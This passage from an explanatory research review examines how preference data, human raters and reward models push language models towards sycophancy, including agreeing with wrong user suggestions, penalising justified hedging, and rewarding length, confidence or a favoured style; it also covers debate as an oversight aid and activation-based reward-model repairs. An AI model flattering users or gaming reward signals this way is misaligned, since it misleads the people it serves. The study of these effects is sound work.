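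The three datasets in the Meta audit differ roughly in how closely raters were tied to the conversations they judged. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on replies in their own conversations. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers played the part of the user and chose the more helpful reply, so they may have had less at stake in the claims. Community Alignment recruited annotators to study how values differ between people, but it is unclear from the audit's description whether they wrote the prompts for the replies they judged.

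The results for invalid moral claims fit the conjecture well, with a gap of +23.4 in Chatbot Arena and +3.4 in HH-RLHF, but other results don't. Over all claims, the gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF. When users with an invalid claim seemed open to correction, Chatbot Arena was the only dataset where the *less* agreeable reply won more often. Perhaps having written the prompt affects people's choices mainly when they are attached to the claim. The datasets also differ in their models, topics and instructions, any of which could produce the same pattern. Testing the conjecture properly would require showing the same replies to the people who wrote the prompts and to independent raters, then comparing their choices.

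Independent raters would not remove every shared bias. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), people who label under the same conditions may all lean the same way. Developers often check quality by looking for raters who disagree with the rest, but this cannot detect a bias that all the raters share. Collecting more votes per pair, which Sharma and colleagues suggest as a way to improve reward models, has the same limitation.

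### Rebalancing the data

Even raters with good judgement can produce data that train a reward model to favour agreeing with users who are wrong. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 answer pairs, one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other disagrees. The user is right in 900 pairs and wrong in 100. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong, so they choose it in 58% of all pairs. A reward model that cannot distinguish users who are right from those who are wrong will learn to favour agreement everywhere, including in the 100 pairs where raters usually preferred disagreement.

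Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and propose that developers audit their data by the validity of the claim, the user's openness and the subject, then reweight it before training. In the example, counting each of the 100 pairs nine times lowers agreement to 50%, which removes the general reward for agreeing. It also removes the reward for agreeing with users who are right, unless the reward model learns to distinguish them from users who are wrong.

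Reweighting helps only if raters choose well in the cases given more weight. Giving extra weight to the invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena would strengthen the preference for agreement, because voters favoured the more agreeable replies to those claims. Those cases need different judgements, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend more representative groups of annotators.

Another remedy is to restrict what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model that scores answers on named traits and learns a weight for each. The researchers fitted it to choices made by Gemma, a Google language model, while Gemma was following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight, even though the constitution discourages it. A developer can require that weight to be zero or negative, but this works only for faults that someone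 has thought to name.

### From choices to trained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited human choices but did not train any model on them. Their separate training experiment used rubrics for AI judges, and their largest effect came from adding a user's profile to the prompt. An audit can show that agreeable answers won more often, but a reward model might learn that pattern weakly, learn it only for some subjects, or exaggerate it. An audit of preference data also cannot show how much of a model's sycophancy comes from other training data.

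Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, compared the two kinds of data in three families of small open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They recorded each model's internal activity when it agreed with a user's stated opinion and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". Pushing the activity along this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but hardly changed OLMo 3. They then measured how far training examples lay along the same direction.

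In all three families, the chosen answers in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones, which fits the earlier audits. But the example answers for supervised fine-tuning scored about as high on average as the preference data, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

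Counting examples does not show which stage has more influence, though. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate an answer, whereas preference training teaches it to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one, so a small but consistent difference between those answers can matter more than the average score. The measure may also pick up cheerfulness, because the highest-scoring examples were full of words like "glad" and "fun".

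The two sources are not fully separate either. Much of the fine-tuning data came from frontier models already trained on preferences, so the smaller models may have picked up raters' tastes by imitating those examples. Yang and colleagues could not trace that influence because those frontier models' developers have not published their training recipes.

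## Experiments on what human judges notice and miss

A rater who picks a pleasant wrong answer over a correct one may have missed the error, noticed it but not minded, or shared the mistaken belief. Each failure needs a different remedy. Fact-checking tools can help a rater who missed the error, but they do little for one who doesn't mind it, and one who shares the belief has no obvious reason to use them.

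A fairly small number of such raters can be enough to give the wrong answer a majority. In the earlier worked example, when raters spotted 40% of errors, the wrong answer won 42% of the time. That would rise to 52% if a quarter of the raters who spotted the error chose the pleasant answer anyway, or to 51% if half of those who missed the error held the false belief themselves and always chose the wrong answer.

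### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to see. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, instructing them in some cases to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" and in others to sound cautious and uncertain. The judges never saw these instructions. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, while a separate group rated overall quality. Since the instructions could also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

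Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors did, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. By the authors' count, cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. The authors knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

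Technical language, another sign of authority, did not have this effect. Crowdworkers reported similar rates of factual error in simple and technical answers, although the authors found fewer errors in the technical ones.

In another part of the study, crowdworkers marked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, and Hosking and colleagues calculated how much each kind lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less. Different people rated overall quality, and nobody had asked them to look for errors, so they may have missed these errors rather than noticed them and not minded.

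Even people who look for errors find it hard to separate accuracy from their general impression. In one experiment, researchers included some answers written for a different request. Crowdworkers marked these down for factual accuracy as well as relevance, even though they were instructed to judge the facts regardless of the request.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), but the correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness made answers seem better or quality made them seem more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality rating. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality, because the two models differ in much besides preference training.

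### Longer explanations

People who read a language model's explanations can be only modestly better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each was to be correct. One measure was the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% for guessing. Participants scored 59–60% with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 75–78%. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

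In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model claimed to be. Some replies, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement such as "I am not sure". Others added a short or a long explanation. People trusted answers with long explanations most and answers with no explanation least. But long explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

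*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a smaller test, in which 28 people tried to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Seeing the model's explanation raised their confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

Participants trusted answers worded "I am sure" more than those worded "I am somewhat sure", and trusted "I am not sure" least. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, probably because they didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. A rater only has to choose between answers, so knowing which one to doubt would still help.

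But preference training may discourage that kind of honesty. In the assertiveness experiment, raters gave the cautious answers the lowest quality ratings. Many of those answers were refusals, and the models had been told to sound uncertain whether or not they had reason to be, so the result doesn't show how raters would treat well-founded doubt.

### What helps raters see errors

Links to sources can make people more discerning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant. Explanations made participants rely more on the assistant's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

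People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a visible contradiction than when there was no explanation. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had such contradictions, so this finding is less secure than the one about sources, but it suggests that people care about errors once they can see them.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested fact-checking aids on a task close to real rating work. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, raters who could search the web judged the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. They were right 75.1% of the time, and taking the majority vote for each sentence raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time.

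The fact-checker was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 60.5% right against 71.3% for the human majority. Jain and colleagues therefore let it decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. They also tried ten ways of helping those people. Showing them the fact-checker's verdict and confidence made them follow it too readily, even when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence helped when it was right and did no harm when it was wrong, raising overall accuracy to 91.3%.

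As raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the aids that pushed them towards a verdict began to make their judgements worse. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers would have to keep adapting such help to their raters.

Even experts can miss errors they do not check for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), specialists testing a system for answering scholarly questions overlooked citations it had invented. The researchers suspect that the specialists did not know this was a common failure and had too little time to look up references. Most of them nevertheless preferred a system that admits its limits to one that attempts an unreliable answer. In another small study, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied on length, formality and the number of citations, and gradually came to accept speculative material as "good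 enough".

People without expertise have even less basis for judging answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, including on validity and trustworthiness.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found almost no correlation (0.10) between how long people spent checking claims and how accurate they were. But participants chose their own pace and may have spent longest on the claims they found hardest, so the correlation is weak evidence about whether raters would be more accurate if a developer gave them all twice as long.

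### Being told you are right

Many questions people ask chatbots have no factual answer to look up. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice about personal conflicts in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

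The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the approving reply, in points on roughly seven-point scales.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone also varied | Imagined dispute, stated source also varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
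| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The approving replies changed participants' views of themselves more than their views of the reply. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. An answer may therefore have already influenced a rater by the time they judge it.

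Cheng and colleagues separated approval from warmth in one experiment by making half the replies sound human and friendly and half sound like a machine. The friendly tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends. This seems to conflict with the ELEPHANT audit of advice data, where raters rewarded gentle wording but did not detectably favour answers that accepted the user's framing. However, the experiment gave people a blunt verdict on their own conduct, real or imagined, while the audit compared ordinary answers that may have differed only slightly in substance.

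The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral reply. According to the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the disapproving chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the live chats, it did so whatever the person had done. Some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to rate it poorly. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral condition was difficult to create because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

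Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made a more realistic comparison, because one of their four chatbots was GPT-5.4-mini with no special personality. The others had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, or objective, which meant putting accuracy before agreement while staying respectful. When a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the objective version's final answers were right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one.

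Two hundred people then discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions of the chatbot. The objective version averaged 3.7 out of 5 for respect, against 4.5 for the strongly sycophantic version. It also scored lower than the ordinary version on satisfaction (3.8 against 4.4) and trust (3.7 against 4.3). But making the chatbot more sycophantic than usual did not significantly improve its ratings. The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough, or people's liking for agreement may have a limit.

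The participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw the accuracy test, so they were not choosing falsehoods over facts. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with feedback from the same four chatbots. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so the objective version received lower ratings without giving noticeably worse or better help on that task.

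### Noticing flattery and not minding

People can recognize sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. Recognizing it did not consistently reduce their trust, since some components of sycophancy were associated with lower trust and others with higher trust. The scale measures excitement as well as uncritical agreement and fawning, so a high score does not necessarily mean that a chatbot misled anyone.

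Without such a prompt, people may not recognize approval as flattery. In the experiments on personal conflicts, participants called the approving and disapproving chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest" about equally often. Those who described the approving chatbot this way had apparently missed its bias, so their high ratings don't show that they would have accepted it knowingly.

A direct comparison gives better evidence that some people don't mind sycophancy. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it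 gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

Many participants chose the sycophantic chatbot more for its company than for its advice. Company is a reasonable thing to want from a conversation, but the choice becomes a problem if a developer treats it as a judgment that the advice was good. Nearly half the participants preferred one of the other two chatbots.

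Some users resent flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collected online discussions of ChatGPT, and in about 1.3% of them users complained that they could no longer trust its judgement of their work. People who post about sycophancy are not typical users, so this figure can't show how common the reaction is.

The evidence that people notice factual errors and don't mind them is much weaker. Visible contradictions made Kim's participants more wary, and the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' misconception test usually chose the correction. Someone who knowingly accepts a flattering account of a quarrel may still object to being told the wrong dose of a medicine.

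### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Debate can give a rater who already believes a falsehood a reason to reconsider. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Consultancy is closer to ordinary chatbot use, because nobody points out what the model has left out.

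Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested consultancy and debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the models could read but the judges could not. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate.

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by using best-of-N to select the arguments most likely to win over a judge. The judges in this part of the study were other language models. Optimizing for approval made the judges more accurate in debates, where an opponent could reply, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the extra skill. It made the judges less accurate when they heard only a single consultant.

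These results depended on evidence that the judges could trust. A tool checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to believe only verified quotes. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was true. The human judges were also trained, and the researchers had selected them partly for the quality of their explanations.

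Later experiments used real-world claims that people may already hold beliefs about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges and four kinds of AI judge gave more accurate verdicts with debate than with consultancy. The human judges were 70.1% accurate with debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied mistaken beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about a scientific or technical topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each person answered a more specific question before and after the intervention. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

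Judges did improve, but their accuracy was still only about eight percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower, so the two methods differed less in final accuracy than in improvement. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

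Debate was less dependable when the judges were AI models. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the mistaken belief, it answered 13% of questions correctly before the debate and 8% afterwards. Under the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. A developer who replaces human raters with a model therefore can't assume that debate will correct the model's mistakes.

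## What reward models score highly

Researchers can find out what a reward model responds to by changing only one feature of an answer and comparing the two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly describes the thought experiment as an illustration of quantum superposition. The second replaces "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes it wrong. The third keeps the error and adds a phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. An open reward model gave them 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66 points, so the error lowered the score by 0.01 and the added phrase raised it by 0.19.

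### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models in this way. Four are recent, and one of those, Skywork-Llama-8B, led the public RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. The fifth uses an older, smaller architecture, DeBERTa.

The test of agreement used multiple-choice questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, limited to those where the reward model scored the correct option highest. This limit matters because deferring to the user can be reasonable for a model that can't judge the question itself. A line such as "I think the answer is 12" was then added to each question, and the reward model scored the options again.

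When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it on 24% to 63% of these questions. The table also includes their results on hedging and length, discussed below.

| Reward model | RewardBench2 accuracy | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a correct suggestion | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Picks the correct solution: concise / padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
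| DeBERTa | 26% | 63% | 60% | 9 | 50% / 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 70% | 43% | 84% | 31 | 79% / 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 24% | 96% | 23 | 85% / 71% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 80% | 58% | nearly 100% | 23 | 81% / 56% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% | 89% | 27 | 75% / 68% |

A reward model can score well overall and still follow wrong suggestions. AllenAI-Llama-8B is ten points more accurate on RewardBench2 than the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but it follows wrong suggestions more often. How often a model follows them also depends on the subject. The AllenAI model followed 76% of wrong suggestions in school mathematics but only 27% on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options.

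The DeBERTa model followed suggestions about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. It had ranked all these questions correctly beforehand, so the 60% in the table also means that even a correct suggestion often made its ranking wrong. Some of its errors probably reflect unstable scores more than deference.

### Full-length answers

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward tilt with answers more like those of a real assistant. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggests an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the assistant's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

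In this test, the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, the figure mentioned earlier. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, as they did for three of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The share of prompts on which agreeing answers scored higher was similar for all three of Shapira's reward models, regardless of size, and slightly larger when the user asked "Are you sure?"

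These figures are rough because the instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user. The model was instructed never to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, so its agreeing answers may also sound more confident. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have favoured this tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Also, not every prompt contains a false belief; in one, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

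They then checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt, drew N answers to each from a different language model, and used the reward model to pick the best. A larger N made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the user where the tilt favoured agreement, and less likely where it favoured correction. Some match was to be expected, since they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to choose the answers. The more useful finding is that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that another model wrote without those instructions.

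Even if a reward model scores correction higher on most prompts, optimization can make a language model more sycophantic overall. Suppose the reward model favours agreement on 35% of prompts, where agreement rises from 40% to 70%, and favours correction on the other 65%, where agreement falls from 10% to 3%. Overall agreement then rises from about 21% to 26%, because the model already rarely agreed on the prompts where correction scored higher. Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model after reinforcement learning than before it, but comparing the two versions cannot show whether higher rewards for agreement caused the increase.

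### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues also tested answers that begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Some penalty for such a hedge is reasonable, because a plain correct answer is more useful than a doubtful one. They propose that a reward model able to judge the question should rank the four possibilities like this:

correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

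All five reward models departed from this order. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 27% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher less than 1% of the time.

A language model trained on these scores would lose reward for admitting doubt even when the doubt was justified. The answers compared here differ only in the hedge, unlike the cautious answers in the earlier assertiveness experiment, so the hedge must lower the score.

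A reward model can also score an answer higher for stating high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence rating to answers from a benchmark, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10), and explained the scale in the prompt. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it had the higher confidence rating, whether the answer was good or bad.

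They tried two remedies. One adjusts the score during reinforcement learning:

adjusted score = s + 2 × (s − average) × (c − 0.5)

Here s is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence rating, the average is a running average of recent scores, and c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If the average is 2, an answer that scores 3 ends up with 4 points when c is 1 and 2 points when c is 0. An answer that scores 1 ends up with 0 points when c is 1 and 2 points when c is 0. Higher stated confidence therefore raises the final score only when the answer scores above the average.

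The other remedy retrains the reward model to reward high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. On school mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with this reward model had a calibration error (the mismatch between its stated confidence and its accuracy) 6.4 points lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

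Neither remedy checks whether an answer is true. Both treat a high score or a rater's choice as a sign of correctness, so a persuasive false answer that scores above average would still get a higher reward if it were stated with certainty.

### Length, politeness and familiar style

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the solutions were similar in length, but it picked the padded correct solution 84% of the time. Its ability to judge the mathematics had not changed, so it was evidently rewarding the extra words.

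Padding had the opposite effect on the four newer models. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, picked the correct solution 81% of the time when the solution was concise and 56% when it was padded. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

The newer models' scores still rose with length on the more varied requests in RewardBench2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Longer answers in RewardBench2 may contain more useful material, so this does not contradict the test with padding.

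Reply length can also correlate with agreement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than other replies, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. A reward model that penalizes length could therefore unintentionally encourage endorsement. But when Lamparth and colleagues trained a model with a length penalty, they found no significant change in its sycophancy.

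Politeness has been tested less thoroughly. In an experiment from *SteerRM* (2026), small markers of politeness in the worse answer of each pair lowered a Skywork reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, a net loss of about one pair in twenty.

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the writing of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured the probability that each of ten language models assigned to a set of answers, relative to the other nine. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to answers to which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigned unusually high probability, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1. But a model trained on such scores could raise its reward by imitating a favoured style, even if people did not like its answers any better.

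### Style against correctness

RM-Bench extends the Schrödinger's cat comparison to 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a good and a bad answer, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A comparison is "normal" when both answers have the same style, "easy" when the good answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" when the bad answer does. A leading reward model of 2024, also from the Skywork series, picked the good answer in 46.6% of the hard comparisons, which is worse than guessing.

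More recently, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, which scored between 45% and 60% on the hard comparisons. The newest of the five, another Skywork model, scored highest. All five were also tested on a second set, built from the votes of Arena users, in which style conflicts with the preferred answer. They did worse there, picking the preferred answer between 20% and 51% of the time and averaging 33%. Style apparently influenced the reward models more than the voters in these cases. Both sets deliberately concentrate on such conflicts, so the results don't measure how often the models err on ordinary requests.

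A reward model can score higher on hard comparisons without getting better at judging substance. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), existing bias corrections improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons but consistently reduced it on the easy ones. A reward model that simply gave elaborate answers lower scores would show the same pattern.

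### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward models. When a reward model processes an answer, its last layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. The score is a weighted sum of these numbers, plus a constant. If some combination of them tracks a superficial feature such as hedging, removing that combination should stop the feature from affecting the score.

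The repair has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of answers that differ in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge.
2. Average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference gives a direction, *p*, in the space of activations.
3. For any new answer with activations *h*, calculate how far *h* extends along *p*, then subtract that part: *h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.
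4. Calculate the score from *h*′ with the original weights.

In a hypothetical reward model with two activations, weighted 0.5 and 1, a plain answer with activations (3, 4) scores 5.5, and its hedged version with activations (1, 4) scores 4.5. The activations differ only in the first number, so *p* is (1, 0). Subtracting the part along *p* leaves (0, 4) for both answers, so both score 4. But if the first number also contained information about correctness, the subtraction would remove it too.

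The repair reduced the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 percentage points to about zero, and average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The repaired reward models still tended to prefer a plain answer on questions they had ranked correctly, and generally preferred a hedged answer on questions they had ranked wrongly.

It also reduced most of the length biases. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the accuracy gap between concise and padded solutions shrank from 25 points to 6, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was not statistically significant. The DeBERTa model's gap almost disappeared, but its accuracy was then below 50% for both kinds of solution, so it was no longer useful for judging the mathematics.

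Removing a length bias from reward models did not always improve the answers they selected. When the models picked the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model. On general requests, a length-adjusted measure showed that the selected answers improved for four of the five reward models but got worse for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues count that decline as a case where correcting a bias reduced the quality it should have protected.

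The strength of the repair also matters. Fein and colleagues tested whether the reward models preferred a "high" confidence label on correct answers and a "low" one on wrong answers. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. In the second model, the directions apparently contained information about which answers were right.

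### Why the repair fails for sycophancy

The same method did not fix agreement with the user. On mathematics questions, it raised the rate at which AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. It also made correct suggestions less helpful. On questions that this reward model had originally got wrong, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 96% of the time before the repair and only 28% afterwards.

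With Skywork-Qwen-8B on a set of reasoning tasks, the repair reduced harmful agreement from 37% to 16%, but it also reduced helpful agreement from 57% to 17%. A user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, and the repair discarded that evidence along with the deference.

Fein and colleagues looked for the reason by training a simple linear classifier on the reward models' activations. They measured how often it ranked a random example of one kind above a random example of another, where guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 84% to nearly 100% at separating padded solutions from concise ones, but only 49% to 77% at separating agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Most of the reward models therefore had no clear linear signal for unjustified agreement that the repair could remove while leaving justified agreement alone. The theoretical penalty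 for agreement has a similar problem, because it works only if the developer knows which beliefs are false.

BiasReducer, a method for repairing reward models, gives some reason for optimism. It learns directions for several traits, including sycophancy, and adjusts only the weights that turn activations into a score. It limits each adjustment to avoid losing too much accuracy on ordinary preference data, and it chooses which adjustments to apply to a new dataset by checking which traits affect the scores most. Liu, Miao and colleagues used a repaired reward model for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found the resulting answers less sycophantic and less needlessly verbose, with similar quality.

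This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it examines what a language model writes after optimization. But the downstream test used only one reward model. The judge rated quality, verbosity and sycophancy but not confidence, which had risen when Lamparth and colleagues penalized length. A lower sycophancy rating also does not show whether the language model still agrees with users who are right.

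### How far the tests generalize

Most of these experiments used open reward models with at most 8 billion parameters. Shapira and colleagues note that deployed systems often use much larger ones, some of them proprietary, whose biases could be stronger, weaker or different. Most of the tests also need questions with known answers, because a researcher has to know which answer should score higher. They are much less informative about a quarrel or a business plan, where no simple fact shows that agreeing with the user is wrong.

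Artificial prompts can change the results considerably. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports a test in which five reward models judged ethical scenarios. When the format was unlike ordinary chat, they were 42% to 59% accurate, which is close to guessing. When the researchers added an instruction that matched the task, the same models were 69% to 79% accurate. Few users type "I think the answer is 12" after a multiple-choice question, so the rates of 24% to 63% might also change with more natural wording.

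Developers who replace the reward model with an AI judge and a written rubric can introduce a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 of 3,602 values as likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it, so the problem seems to depend on which values the rubric rewards and how it describes them.

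A reward model's scores also cannot show how sycophantic a language model was before preference training. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on their open model families after each stage of training. In every case, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92% of its score after preference training.

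## Experiments that train models on approval

Rewarding a model for winning approval should win it more approval, but it is less clear whether its work also becomes more correct. Researchers can test this by training a model on an approval signal and having people judge its work before and after training, on tasks with known answers.

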